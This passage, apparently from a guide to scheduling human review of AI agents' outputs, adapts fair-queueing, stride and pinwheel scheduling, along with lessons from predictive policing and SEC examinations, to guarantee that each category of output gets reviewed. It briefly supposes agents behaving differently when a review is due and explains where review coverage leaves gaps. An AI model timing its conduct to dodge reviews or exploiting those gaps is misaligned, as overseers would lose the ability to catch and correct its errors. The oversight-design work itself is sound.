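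If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer's long-run split between them is random, with odds that depend only on the balls in the urn at the start. No amount of patrolling reveals that the rates are equal. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the share of visits to the area with the 11% rate is certain to approach 100%. From an even split, that area gains about 11 balls for every 10 the other gains, so it gets slightly more visits, which produce more recorded crime and still more visits.

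Ensign and colleagues also simulated the urn with data from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents started with 609 balls and the next with 379. Estimates of drug use implied that the first area should get 56.7% of the patrols, but the simulated police ended up going there every time. Adding crimes reported by residents, which enter the records wherever the police are, reduced the error but didn't remove it. When the researchers simulated PredPol, a commercial policing system, its allocations varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on the right shares.

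The researchers' remedy is to discount the incidents police discover in an area by how often they visit it. If 90% of visits are to one area, the software discards 90% of the incidents that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in the other area. With this change, the urn moved towards the true proportions, and PredPol's allocations fluctuated around them. The remedy still needs at least occasional visits to both areas, because the software has no discovered incidents to adjust in an area that officers never visit.

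Ensign and colleagues wanted patrols to be proportional to crime. A review schedule has a different aim, and sending every reviewer to the category with the higher index may be correct. But in both cases, the number of problems found can be mistaken for the number that exist. After 30 days, the example company's records would show about 90 bad payments, 15 bad production changes and no bad items in the other three categories. A manager who divided review time according to those counts would give none to those three. Counting bad items per review corrects the comparison between payments and production changes, but the records would still show zero bad items in zero reviews for code changes.

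From the first day, a strict ranking gives the neglected area no chance of a visit, so it can keep selecting a category that isn't the worst. In this respect it is worse than the urn, which always leaves that area some chance, however small.

Complaints and failures can reveal some bad items without a review, much as residents' reports reveal crime. The policing model assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas, but the paper acknowledges that real reporting is uneven. Reporting of agents' errors would be very uneven. Customers will usually notice an overcharge, but a code change with a silent defect may cause no complaint for months.

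### The investment advisers that the SEC never examined

Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has used risk to schedule its examinations of investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money. Before that, it tried to examine each firm at least once every five years and concentrated on the activities it thought riskiest.

GAO's *Mutual Fund Industry* (2005), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes how the SEC missed abuses involving market timing, the rapid trading of fund shares to profit from out-of-date prices. Some advisers secretly let favoured customers do this against their funds' stated rules. SEC staff did not examine funds for it before late 2003 because they believed that funds had good financial reasons to control it themselves. After state regulators discovered the abuse, the SEC investigated and found that nearly half of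 the 80 largest funds had undisclosed arrangements of this kind.

The SEC responded by ranking firms by risk. According to GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2007), the SEC aimed to examine the riskiest tenth every three years and a small random sample of the rest each year. About 70% of advisers had no risk rating from an earlier examination when this approach began. For firms it had never examined, the SEC calculated a score from public disclosures. The disclosures showed conflicts of interest, such as performance fees, but not how well a firm controlled them.

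Among firms examined in 2006, only 25% of those rated higher-risk kept that rating afterwards, partly because some had fixed problems found on an earlier visit. Of those rated lower-risk, 9% turned out to be higher-risk. In a separate set of more than 225 one-day visits to recently registered firms with low ratings, 15% turned out to be higher-risk.

The ranking was informative, since an examiner was nearly three times as likely to find a higher-risk firm in the top group as in the bottom group. But the bottom group was nine times as large. If the 2006 rates held for all advisers, about 8% of them were higher-risk firms with a low rating, and only 2.5% were higher-risk firms rated correctly. This estimate is rough because the firms examined may not have been typical, but it suggests that most of the higher-risk firms were in the group the SEC examined least.

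The SEC's *FY 2017 Congressional Budget Justification* reports that the agency examined about 10% of advisers in fiscal year 2015. These firms managed more than 30% of the industry's assets, so the choice was sensible by the SEC's own measure. But the agency had never examined roughly 40% of all advisers, even though it had already begun an initiative aimed at such firms (SEC, 2014). In fiscal year 2017, it examined about 15% of advisers and still had never examined nearly 35%, or about 4,400 firms, according to its *Fiscal Year 2019 Congressional Budget Justification*.

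Some of those firms had only recently registered, so the figure overstates how many the SEC had passed over for years. Even so, examining firms strictly in turn at 15% a year would reach all of them in about seven years. Annual coverage was only slightly higher in fiscal year 2021, at 16% of a larger population, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Registered Investment Adviser Examinations* (2022). Proskauer's *2026 SEC Examination Priorities for Investment Advisers* (2025), a law firm's summary, reports that never-examined advisers were also among the SEC's priorities for 2026.

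### When to leave a category unread

Leaving a category unreviewed is sometimes the right choice. If the example company reviewed 20 internal edits a day, it would have 20 fewer minutes for reviewing payments. On current estimates, the edit reviews would prevent 0.02 units of harm, while the payment reviews they replaced would have prevented 1.3 units. The main benefit of reviewing the edits would be information, which is useful only if it could change what people do.

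The earlier break-even calculation for harm also works for the chance that an output is bad. Internal edits would deserve time now spent on payments only if about 6.7% of them were bad, and the estimate is 0.1%. If reviewers recently read several hundred randomly chosen edits and found one bad one, the company can safely leave the category unread for a while. For code changes, the break-even chance is also 6.7%, but the estimate is 2%, so a fairly ordinary error in that estimate would change the decision. For customer messages, the break-even chance is lower, at 5%, and the estimate is 1%.

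A company may also do without reviews if it gets reliable labels from elsewhere. For example, automatic checks against the original invoices might catch nearly every wrong payment amount. Software may also be better than people at the task, as Anthropic's classifier was at judging dangerous commands, and people's time is then better spent testing the software. Reviewing an agent has little value if the company is about to retire it and nobody can reverse its actions, because there will be no later actions to improve.

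A plausible argument that a category is safe isn't enough. The SEC had one about market timing but didn't check it against even a few funds. Evidence also goes out of date. GAO warned that a fund's risk rating can become outdated when, for instance, its compliance officer leaves, and an agent's record can become outdated when it gets a new model or tool. For each category it leaves unread, the company should write down the evidence, the share of bad items that would reverse the decision, and the date or event after which someone must look again.

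## Giving each category a guaranteed share of reviewer time

To make sure a category gets read, a company has to set aside review time for it that higher-ranked categories can't take. Computer network designers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A network splits data into blocks called packets, and a *switch*, which passes packets from one line to another, can forward only as many as the outgoing line can carry. Most switches forwarded packets in order of arrival, so a computer that sent more packets got more of the line.

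In *On Packet Switches With Infinite Storage*, Nagle (1985) compared network congestion to the overgrazing of common land. Each computer does better by sending more, but when all of them do so, the network carries less. He proposed that the switch keep a separate queue for each source and take one packet from every non-empty queue in turn. A computer that sends too many packets then lengthens only its own queue.

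Categories of output can crowd each other out in the same way. If the example company's reviewers opened items in order of arrival, each category would get time roughly in proportion to the minutes it needs. Internal edits would get about 640 of the 1,500 minutes, and production changes would get about 27, enough to review four or five of them. If the agents then made twice as many internal edits, the time for production changes would fall to about 19 minutes.

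Taking turns gives a source with long packets more of the line's capacity than one with short packets. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989) set out to correct this flaw in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*. Similarly, if a reviewer read one payment, one customer message and one code change in turn, each round would last 14.5 minutes, and code changes would take 69% of the time.

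Their algorithm allocates transmission time rather than turns. In one simulation, a source sent packets at twice the rate the line could carry, alongside a file transfer and an interactive session. When a single queue handled packets in order of arrival, the file transfer and interactive session got almost nothing. Fair queueing gave them their full shares. The flooding source got much less than its own share, because the algorithm counted even the packets it dropped against that share.

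### Max-min fairness and the ideal schedule

Demers and colleagues used a definition of fairness called *max-min fairness*. An allocation is max-min fair if it meets three conditions:

1. Nobody gets more than they asked for.
2. No other allocation that satisfies the first condition gives a larger amount to whoever gets least.
3. The second condition still holds for everyone else after removing that user and the amount they received.

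Each category starts with an equal share of reviewer time. Any category that needs less keeps only what it needs, and the others split the rest equally. Suppose the example company adds a sixth category, travel bookings, which needs 100 minutes of review a day. An equal share of 1,500 minutes is 250. Travel bookings take 100, and the other five categories, which all need at least 600, get 280 each.

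The definition assumes that all users have an equal right to the resource. That may suit people who share a network, but a category of outputs has no rights, and the company cares about harm. Giving each of the original five categories 300 minutes would prevent about 55 units of harm a day, half of what the ranking prevents.

Weights give some categories a larger share of reviewer time than others. Demers and colleagues allowed for weights but remarked that "the truly vexing problem is the politics of assigning the priorities". A company can expect the same arguments when one team's outputs delay the review of another's.

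Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, analysed an ideal version of weighted sharing. In *generalised processor sharing*, the server works on every category at once and splits its effort exactly by weight. Let φ_i be the weight of category i, and S_i the minutes of service it receives during some interval. If category i has work waiting throughout the interval, then for every other category j

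S_i / S_j ≥ φ_i / φ_j

Multiplying out and adding up over all categories shows that category i gets at least this share of the server's time:

g_i = φ_i / (φ_1 + φ_2 + … + φ_N)

With weights of 6 for payments, 3 for customer messages and 4 for code changes, payments get at least 6/13, or 46%, of reviewer time. When no customer messages are waiting, payments and code changes split the time 6 to 4, so payments get 60%. Any share a category doesn't use goes to the others, so reviewers are never idle while anything is waiting.

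### Weighted fair queueing, step by step

A real reviewer has to finish one item before starting another. *Weighted fair queueing* calculates when each item would finish under the ideal schedule, and the reviewer reads items in that order:

1. Keep a clock of *virtual time*, which starts at zero when work first arrives. For each minute of review it advances by 1 divided by the total weight of the categories that would still have work under the ideal schedule. It therefore runs faster when fewer categories are competing.
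2. When an item arrives, give it a start number. This is the current virtual time or the finish number of the previous item in its category, whichever is later.
3. Add the item's review minutes divided by its category's weight. The result is the item's finish number.
4. Whenever the reviewer becomes free, choose the waiting item with the lowest finish number.

Suppose payments, messages and code changes all have long queues when the day starts. Each payment adds 3/6, or 0.5, to the finish numbers in its category, each message adds 1.5/3, also 0.5, and each code change adds 10/4, or 2.5. The first five payments and the first five messages have finish numbers from 0.5 to 2.5, and the first code change has 2.5. If ties go to the shorter item, the reviewer reads the five payments and five messages, then the code change, and finishes after 32.5 minutes. Payments have had 15 minutes, messages 7.5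 and code changes 10, in proportion to their shares.

Because a start number can't be earlier than the current virtual time, a category that had nothing to review all morning doesn't get those hours back in the afternoon. A category that used the spare reviewer time that morning isn't penalized for it later. Parekh and Gallager contrast this with an earlier method called virtual clock. In their example, one source has the line to itself for 900 seconds before a second source sends 450 packets. Virtual clock forwards all 450 before any new packet from the first source, even though the first source's earlier use hadn't delayed anyone else's packets, while weighted fair queueing alternates between the two sources.

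### How far behind a category can fall

Parekh and Gallager proved that weighted fair queueing never finishes an item later than the ideal schedule would by more than the length of the longest review. The same limit applies to how far any category's total reviewer time can fall behind its ideal total. In the running example, the longest review takes 10 minutes, so no category is ever more than 10 minutes behind.

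An item is late only if the reviewer was already reviewing another item when it arrived. A customer message that arrives one minute into a ten-minute review of a code change must wait nine minutes, even if it would have finished first under the ideal schedule.

These limits apply to minutes of service and don't bound how long an item waits, because a category that sends more work than its share can handle will build up a backlog under any schedule. To limit the wait, the company must also limit arrivals, which Parekh and Gallager do with a *leaky bucket*. The bucket gains permits at a steady rate ρ and holds at most σ of them. An item can enter the queue only by using permits equal to its length, so at most σ + ρt minutes of work can enter in any t minutes.

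If ρ is no higher than the category's guaranteed share g, the backlog under the ideal schedule never exceeds σ. The server clears that backlog at a rate of at least g, so every admitted item finishes within

σ / g

of its arrival. Weighted fair queueing adds at most the length of the largest item.

Suppose one reviewer guarantees 40% of their time, or 24 minutes an hour, to production changes. The release system admits 24 minutes of production changes an hour, with bursts of up to 30 minutes, or five changes. The reviewer will finish every admitted change within 30/0.4 + 10, or 85 minutes, however many messages and edits the other agents produce. A strict ranking can't guarantee this for any category below the top. The company can find the worst delay under the ideal schedule more exactly by simulating only the case where every category receives as much work as its bucket allows from the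 start. Parekh and Gallager proved that delays are longest in this case.

The guarantee starts when an item enters the queue, so it excludes time spent waiting for a permit. In a heavily overloaded category, most items never get a permit, so the company can promise a prompt review only for those it admits.

Nothing similar stops a category from getting ahead of its share. Suppose every item takes one minute to review. One category has a weight of 10 and nine items waiting, while 90 small categories each have a weight of 1 and one item waiting. The large category is entitled to a tenth of the time. But its items have finish numbers from 0.1 to 0.9, and all the others have 1.0, so the reviewer reads its nine items before any others. By then, the ideal schedule would have given it only 0.9 minutes. The shares even out later, but the small categories may wait longer than they should, given their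 weights.

### Deficit round robin

Weighted fair queueing has to track virtual time and keep items sorted. Shreedhar and Varghese, in *Efficient Fair Queuing using Deficit Round Robin*, described a simpler method that gives each category nearly the same share. Each category has a *quantum*, the number of reviewer minutes it receives per round, and a running credit of unused minutes.

```
set every category's credit to 0
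repeat:
    for each category with items waiting:
        add its quantum to its credit
        while an item is waiting and needs no more than the credit:
            review the item
            subtract its minutes from the credit
        if nothing is waiting:
            set the credit to 0
```

Take quanta of 6 minutes for payments, 3 for customer messages and 4 for code changes, with all three queues full. A reviewer reads two payments and two messages in every round. A code change takes ten minutes, so its category has to save up:

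| Round | Code-change credit after adding 4 | Code changes read | Credit carried over |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern then repeats, so the reviewer reads code changes in rounds 3, 5, 8 and 10. Ten rounds contain 20 payments (60 minutes), 20 messages (30 minutes) and 4 code changes (40 minutes). Their shares of reviewer time are 46%, 23% and 31%, which match the proportions set by the quanta.

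Shreedhar and Varghese proved that after any number of rounds, a category that always has items waiting is short of its due by less than the length of the largest item. In each round, the minutes it uses plus the credit it keeps equal its quantum plus the credit it brought in. Adding this up over K rounds cancels all the intermediate credits and leaves

minutes received = K × quantum − remaining credit

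The remaining credit must be smaller than the next item, because otherwise the reviewer would have read that item. After two rounds, for example, code changes have 8 minutes of credit because the reviewer has not yet spent any time on them.

The proof doesn't cover a category whose queue sometimes empties. Shreedhar and Varghese conjectured that a similar limit holds in that case, and their simulations supported it. This gap in the proof hardly matters for the example company's overloaded queue, since every category can have a backlog all day. Shreedhar and Varghese also simulated 20 sources sharing a network line, one of which sent three times as many packets as each of the others. With a single queue in order of arrival, that source took far more than its share. Deficit round robin kept the split within 0.5% of equal, whether packets had a constant size, random sizes or a mixture of very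 short and very long ones.

Deficit round robin is weaker on delay, because a short item that arrives just after its category's turn may have to wait while every other category uses a full quantum. Shreedhar and Varghese suggest a variant, DRR+, for urgent traffic. Each urgent category has an agreed limit on how much it sends per period. If it stays within the limit, it goes to the front of the line when an item reaches its empty queue. If it exceeds the limit, it goes to the back. A company could treat approval requests this way, because the agent is idle until someone answers.

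### Shares by chance and by count

Operating systems divide processor time among programs, and two of their methods also work for dividing reviewer time. In *Lottery Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl give each program some number of tickets, and the scheduler draws a ticket at random before each turn to choose which program runs. *Lottery and Stride Scheduling* (Waldspurger, 1995) shows that a program with t of the T tickets wins an average of n × t/T times in n draws. The typical error in that count grows with the square root of n, so it shrinks as a fraction of all the draws.

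A lottery guarantees each category its share of reviewer time only on average, so a category with a small share can go a whole day without review. If the example company divided its 1,500 minutes a day into 150 ten-minute blocks, a category with 2% of the lottery tickets would win an average of three blocks a day, but on about one day in 21 it would win none. That is a drawback if the share is meant to ensure that somebody looks at the category.

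*Stride scheduling* replaces the draw with a count. Each category has a *stride*, a fixed number divided by its tickets, and a running total called its pass. The scheduler chooses the category with the lowest pass, then adds the stride to it. Suppose production changes, payments and customer messages hold three, two and one tickets. If the fixed number is 6, their strides are 2, 3 and 6:

| Turn | Production changes | Payments | Messages | Chosen |
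|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | Production changes |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Payments |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 6 | Production changes |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 6 | Production changes |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | 6 | Payments |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | 6 | Messages |

A fixed order breaks the tie on turn 4. The six turns split three, two and one, and then the sequence repeats. The error between any two categories never exceeds one turn, however long the schedule runs. But if there are many categories with very unequal numbers of tickets, one of them can still be several turns away from its exact share of the total. Waldspurger's hierarchical version, which groups categories in a tree, reduces this error. In *Stride Scheduling*, Waldspurger and Weihl (1995) report much better accuracy and less variation in waiting time than with lotteries.

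A lottery needs no record of past turns, so adding or removing a category takes effect at the next draw. It is also harder to predict, which matters if an agent or its operator might behave differently when a review is due.

Waldspurger also describes a compromise, the multi-winner lottery. The scheduler lines up all the tickets, draws one at random and picks the other winners at equal intervals from it. With 50 winners per draw, a category that holds 2% of the tickets is certain to win one of the 50 blocks. If the scheduler then shuffles the winners, it is hard to predict which block the category will get.

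### Where reviewers differ from network links

Weighted fair queueing and deficit round robin both use a packet's length before sending it, but the exact length of a review is unknown until it ends. Stride scheduling can account for the time afterwards, by advancing the pass in proportion to the minutes used. If a ten-minute block for code changes runs to 25 minutes, the category's pass goes up by two and a half strides, and the category waits correspondingly longer for its next turn. In lottery scheduling, a program that used only a fifth of its turn has its tickets multiplied by five until it next wins. Deficit round robin needs a small change to account for time afterwards. The reviewer opens an item whenever the category's credit is above zero, and the software then deducts the actual time, even if this leaves the credit negative.

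People also lose time when they change subject. A reviewer who moves from payments to code has to recall different rules and open different tools. Larger quanta in the same proportions reduce the number of changes but lengthen the wait for a turn. The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each change costs one minute:

| Quanta for payments, messages and code changes | Changes of subject per 130 minutes of reading | Working time lost | Longest wait for payments' next turn, excluding changes |
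|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6, 3 and 4 minutes | 24 | 16% | 13 minutes |
| 15, 7.5 and 10 minutes | 12 | 8% | 17.5 minutes |
| 60, 30 and 40 minutes | 3 | 2% | 70 minutes |

The middle row looks like a good choice if payments become hard to recover after an hour. Waldspurger notes the same trade-off for processors, where giving a task several turns in a row saves switching time but makes waits more variable. Measurements on processors are a poor guide to how people switch, so the company should measure how quickly its own reviewers work after a change of subject before it chooses a block length.

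The example company also has five reviewers, whereas the proofs assume a single server. The company can have the scheduler assign blocks of time to whoever becomes free. The long-run shares will be nearly right, but the exact delay limits no longer apply because all five reviewers may be in the middle of long items when something urgent arrives.

The greatest difference is that most items in most categories of an overloaded review queue will never be reviewed, whereas a network usually drops few packets and senders can resend them. Which items reviewers choose within a category therefore matters as much as the category's share of their time.

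Within each queue, the network algorithms send packets in order of arrival. Nagle showed why this works badly under overload. Packets on the early internet had a limited lifetime, 15 seconds by default. When packets arrive faster than the switch can forward them, the queue grows until the wait equals that lifetime. Packets that still get through have almost no time left and expire at the next switch. Nagle concluded that an overloaded network like this would eventually drop every packet, even if its switches had unlimited storage.

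A company that kept unread items for 24 hours and reviewed the oldest first would have the same problem. If a reviewer had to refer a doubtful payment to a specialist before the 24 hours ran out, the specialist would have almost no time to act. Dropping the last item in the longest queue, as networks commonly do with packets to make room, would be no better here because it would discard the newest payments.

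The reviewer should choose items within a category by risk score or at random. Choosing the highest-scoring items prevents more harm if the scores are accurate. Random sampling shows how common problems are across the whole category, including among items the monitor rated as safe. Since the guaranteed share exists largely to reveal risks that the company has underestimated, at least part of it should go to randomly chosen items.

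### Floors first, then the ranking

A review schedule can combine guaranteed shares with the priority index. Every category gets a floor, and the ranking decides how to use the remaining time:

1. Each category earns credit steadily through the day at the rate of its floor. A floor of 20 code changes needs 200 minutes, so over a five-hour reading day the category earns 40 minutes of credit an hour.
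2. When a reviewer becomes free, the software looks for categories with credit and items waiting. The reviewer takes an item from the one with the most credit, and the software deducts the time used.
3. If no such category exists, the reviewer takes the item with the highest priority index in the whole queue.
4. If a category has nothing waiting, its credit returns to zero, and the ranking gets the time it would have used.

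In the running example, a floor of 20 reviews in each of the five categories takes 430 minutes and leaves 1,070 for the ranking:

| Category | Floor minutes | Minutes from the ranking | Items reviewed | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Production changes | 120 | 480 | 100 | 100% |
| B. Payments | 60 | 590 | 217 | 27% |
| C. Customer messages | 30 | 0 | 20 | 0.5% |
| D. Code changes | 200 | 0 | 20 | 2% |
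| E. Internal edits and queries | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0.1% |

The floors for production changes and payments don't change the schedule, because reviewers would have read those items anyway. The other three floors move 250 minutes of reviewer time away from payments, mostly to code changes. If the company's estimates are right, the schedule prevents about 98 units of harm a day with the floors, compared with 110 without them.

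Those 12 units are the price of insurance against wrong estimates. The next table compares three schedules if the estimates are right, and if 20% of code changes are bad instead of 2%:

| Schedule | Harm prevented if estimates are right | Harm prevented if 20% of code changes are bad |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ranking alone | 110 | 110 |
| Floors of 20 reviews, then ranking | 98 | 134 |
| Equal shares of 300 minutes | 55 | 109 |

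With floors, reviewers would find about four bad code changes on the first day, when the company expected one every two or three days. The company could then correct its estimate and move code changes to the top of the ranking, which would prevent far more than 134 units. With the ranking alone, the error would stay hidden. Equal shares would reveal it, but they give up half the benefit of the ranking on every ordinary day. (How large a floor must be depends on what share of bad items the company needs to detect, which is a question of sampling.)

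Time left unused in a category's floor should automatically go to the ranked part of the schedule. If only eight code changes arrive on a quiet day, reviewing them takes 80 minutes of their floor, and the other 120 can go to 40 more payments chosen by rank. If those 120 minutes stayed reserved, reviewers would be idle while other outputs waited. If two of the five reviewers are off sick, the lost time comes out of the ranked part. Capacity drops to 900 minutes, the floors still take 430, and the remaining 470 cover 78 of the other 80 production changes.

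A company can set a floor in minutes or in reviews. If code changes grow more complicated and take 15 minutes each to review instead of 10, a floor of 20 reviews will need 300 minutes instead of 200, leaving less time for other categories. A floor of 200 minutes protects those categories but yields only 13 reviews. A floor in reviews makes sense where the company needs a certain amount of evidence, provided that someone checks how much time it uses.

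### Sharing within a category and between stages

The same method can divide a category's time among smaller ones. *API Priority and Fairness*, part of the documentation for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, describes how to do this at two levels. The system sorts incoming requests into priority levels and limits each level separately, so that one level can't use up the capacity another needs. Within a level, fair queueing prevents any single stream of requests from crowding out the rest. In the running example, the five broad categories could have floors like those above, and the 40 small categories within each could take turns receiving part of that floor.

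Sharing becomes unfair if the schedule doesn't account for where items came from. Shreedhar and Varghese call one case the parking lot problem, after a crowded car park with a single exit. Four streams of packets join a line one after another, and each junction alternates between packets already on the line and those joining it. The last stream to join gets half the line's capacity, the one before it gets a quarter, and the first two get an eighth each.

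Review items can pass through several stages that each merge them with other items. A team lead might forward items to a department, which mixes them equally with its own and forwards them to a central reviewer, who does the same. Each stage looks fair to the people who run it but halves the original team's share. The company can avoid this if each item keeps its category label throughout and the central queue allocates time by category.

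### How floors can starve a category without one

Floors protect only the categories that have them. It seems reasonable to give none to production changes, because they rank first and reviewers read all 100 anyway. But the ranking gets only the time that the floors leave. Suppose the other four teams each ask for a larger floor, and the company agrees. One review from each of their categories takes 15.5 minutes in total:

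| Floor for each of the other four categories | Minutes the floors take | Production changes reviewed |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 reviews a day | 310 | 100 |
| 60 reviews a day | 930 | 95 |
| 90 reviews a day | 1,395 | 17 |
| 97 reviews a day | 1,503.5 | 0 |

At 97 reviews, the company no longer reviews any production changes, its most dangerous category, though nobody decided to stop. Each request looked modest, and the floors are all met to within a few minutes of reviewer time. Checking only the floors would not reveal that production changes go unreviewed, because that category has no floor.

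New categories are exposed in the same way until they get their own guaranteed share of reviewer time, so the catch-all category for unlisted outputs needs a guaranteed share too.

Using weights instead of fixed floors gives every weighted category some reviewer time, but the guaranteed shares can shrink unnoticed. Code changes with a weight of 4 out of 13 are guaranteed about 31% of the time. If the company adds five more categories with a weight of 4 each, the total rises to 33 and the guarantee falls to 12%, even though the weight for code changes is still 4. Demers and colleagues note that shares can instead be absolute fractions of a network line's capacity, which guarantee a minimum level of service. With absolute floors, the company can add up the guarantees and see when they exceed its review capacity.

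The company should therefore set a floor, or guaranteed minimum of reviewer time, for every category it intends to review, including those that currently rank first. The floors should together fit within capacity on a day when reviewers are absent and leave some time to assign by rank. For production changes, the floor should cover all 100 items, which take 600 minutes. This changes nothing on an ordinary day, but anyone who wants a larger floor for another category will then have to take the time from one where the resulting loss can be shown.

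## Setting the longest permitted gap between reviews

A company can meet a floor of one review a day by reviewing a category at nine on Monday morning and again at five on Tuesday afternoon, 32 hours later. If the agents in that category start to fail at ten on Monday, nobody finds out until Tuesday afternoon. Assigning a category a share of reviewer time sets only the average frequency of its reviews. Where reviewers can reverse a mistake only for a limited time, the company may also need to limit the *gap*, the time between two successive reviews in the same category.

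### Priority that grows with waiting

The obvious remedy for long waits is *ageing*, which raises an item's priority the longer it waits. Kleinrock proposed a version in the 1960s that he called delay-dependent priority. Gupta, Hemachandra and Venkateswaran (2018), in *Some parametrized dynamic priority policies for 2-class M/G/1 queues*, give its formula:

priority at time t = (t − τ) × b

Here τ is the time the item arrived and b is the rate at which its category gains priority. A free reviewer takes the item with the highest priority. Suppose payments gain 3 points a minute and internal edits gain 1. An edit arrives at 9:00 and a payment at 9:20. A reviewer who becomes free at 9:24 takes the edit, because it has 24 points and the payment has 12. At 9:30 both have 30 points, and after that the payment is ahead.

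Research on hospital queues calls this an *accumulating priority queue*. For two categories, the average wait in the slower-gaining one is

W_low = W_0 / ((1 − ρ) × (1 − ρ_high × (1 − b_low / b_high)))

where ρ is the total load, ρ_high the load of the faster-gaining category, and W_0, as before, the average time until the reviewer finishes the current item. In the earlier example, a busy category with a load of 0.90 ranked above a small one with a load of 0.05. Ageing gives a range of outcomes between strict priority and order of arrival:

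| How fast the busy category gains priority | Busy category's wait | Small category's wait |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same rate as the small one (order of arrival) | 20 W_0 | 20 W_0 |
| Twice as fast | 19 W_0 | 36 W_0 |
| Ten times as fast | 15 W_0 | 105 W_0 |
| Strict priority | 10 W_0 | 200 W_0 |

*High-Priority Expected Waiting Times in the Delayed Accumulating Priority Queue* (2020) adds a second setting that delays when lower-priority items start to gain points. This delay moves the result closer to strict priority.

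Other kinds of ageing use fixed head starts. Under the due-date rule that Gupta and colleagues describe, each item gets a number equal to its arrival time plus an allowance for its category, and the item with the lowest number goes first. If payments have no allowance and edits have four hours, a payment can overtake an edit only if it arrives less than four hours after the edit. In another version, an item that has waited for a set time moves to the back of the queue with the next-higher priority.

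### Why ageing fails in an overloaded queue

All these methods work well while reviewers can keep up. Oz, Shneer and Ziedins (2020), in *Static vs accumulating priorities in healthcare queues under heavy loads*, examined what happens when they can't. The model has one server and three categories that each bring about a third of the work. Their priorities grow at rates of 3, 2 and 1. At a load of 0.999, the formulas give these average times in the system, measured in lengths of an average review:

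| Category | Strict priority | Accumulating priority |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top | 2.5 | 546 |
| Middle | 5.5 | 818 |
| Bottom | 2,998 | 1,635 |

Ageing nearly halves the lowest category's wait, but makes the top category wait more than 200 times as long as it would without ageing. As the load approaches 1, every category's wait grows without limit, in proportion to 1/b. Above 1, all the queues keep growing, provided that removing any one category would leave a load reviewers could handle. When the load is high, Oz and colleagues recommend ranking at least the lowest category strictly below the others, which protects the others but leaves the lowest to wait indefinitely.

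The running example is much more overloaded than that, and ageing doesn't get its bottom categories reviewed. Suppose each category gains priority in proportion to its index, so a production change gains 0.083 points a day and a code change 0.020. Production changes and payments alone need twice the available time. After 30 days, reviewers would be reading production changes that were 12.5 days old and payments that were 15.6 days old, each with about 1.04 points. The oldest code change would have waited all 30 days but have only 0.6 points, and it would fall further behind every day. The company would still read no code changes, customer messages or internal edits, and it would now read everything else too late.

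For all five categories to get some reviews, none could gain priority more than about 4.5% more slowly than the average. The order would then be effectively first come, first served. Fixed head starts have the same effect, because a head start of four hours makes almost no difference when every item a reviewer opens is about four weeks old.

### Timing the category instead of the item

The trouble comes from timing items that nobody will ever have time to read. A team can avoid this by keeping one clock for each category and resetting it whenever a reviewer reads any item from that category. The example company then has five clocks, however large the backlog grows. When a clock runs out, the reviewer can open a new or randomly chosen item from that category and doesn't have to start with the oldest.

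The company still has to check that it can keep all its promises at once. In *pinwheel scheduling*, time consists of equal slots, and a reviewer serves one category in each. Category i has a whole number a_i and must get at least one slot in every a_i consecutive slots. The *density* of a set of gaps is the share of slots it needs at a minimum:

density = 1/a_1 + 1/a_2 + … + 1/a_n

No schedule exists if the density is above 1. A density below 1 isn't always enough, because two categories can need the same slot.

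Always reviewing the category closest to its limit can fail even when some schedule would meet every limit. For example, if the longest permitted gaps are 3, 4, 5 and 8 slots and ties go to the shortest gap, the categories with gaps of 3 and 8 both reach their limits in the 16th slot, and one has to miss. A reviewer who instead repeats the order 4, 5, 3, 8, 4, 3, 5, 3 (naming each category by its gap) never misses a limit.

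### A schedule with gaps of 3, 6, 8 and 12

Suppose one of the example company's five reviewers works in ten-minute slots, 30 a day, while the other four follow the ranking. The company wants that reviewer to look at production changes at least every 3 slots, payments every 6, code changes every 8 and customer messages every 12. The density is

1/3 + 1/6 + 1/8 + 1/12 = 17/24, or about 0.71

Giving code changes exactly every eighth slot would not work if production changes took exactly every third, because the two would collide within 24 slots. Serving code changes every six slots solves this, and the whole schedule then repeats after 12:

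| Category | Longest permitted gap | Slots in each cycle of 12 | Actual gap |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Production changes | 3 | 1, 4, 7, 10 | 3 |
| Payments | 6 | 2, 8 | 6 |
| Code changes | 8 | 3, 9 | 6 |
| Customer messages | 12 | 5 | 12 |
| Free | – | 6, 11, 12 | – |

Internal edits can take slot 6, which raises the density to 0.79 and leaves two slots in each cycle for the ranking. All five categories then have a promised gap. The reviewer spends 100 minutes a day on code changes, messages and edits, time that would have gone to payments under the ranking. If the company's estimates are right, review then prevents about 105 units of harm a day instead of 110.

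That uses fewer units than the floors of 20 reviews, which use 12, but it provides less evidence because the reviewer reads only about five code changes a day instead of 20.

Slots count reading time, but harm depends on elapsed time. The reviewer reads for 300 minutes of an eight-hour day, so six slots take about 96 minutes on average, and much longer if they run overnight. If the company can recover a payment only within an hour, it needs a gap of no more than three slots, or about 48 minutes.

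### The 5/6 threshold

Any set of whole-number gaps with a density of at most 5/6 has a schedule. Chan and Chin conjectured this in 1993, and Kawamura proved it in *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (2026). The company can therefore test its promises by adding up a few fractions before looking for a schedule.

The threshold can't be any higher, because no schedule can meet maximum gaps of 2, 3 and n, however large n is. Whenever the third category gets a slot, the first category must get the slots just before and after it, because it can't miss two in a row. The second category then misses three consecutive slots, which breaks its limit. The density of this set is 5/6 + 1/n, so even if the third category needed only one slot in a million, the limits would be impossible to meet at a density barely above 5/6.

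Kawamura's proof reduces infinitely many cases to a finite list that a computer can check:

1. Find the longest gap. If two categories share it, merge them into one category with half that gap, since the two can take turns in its slots. If only one category has it, shorten it to the next longest.
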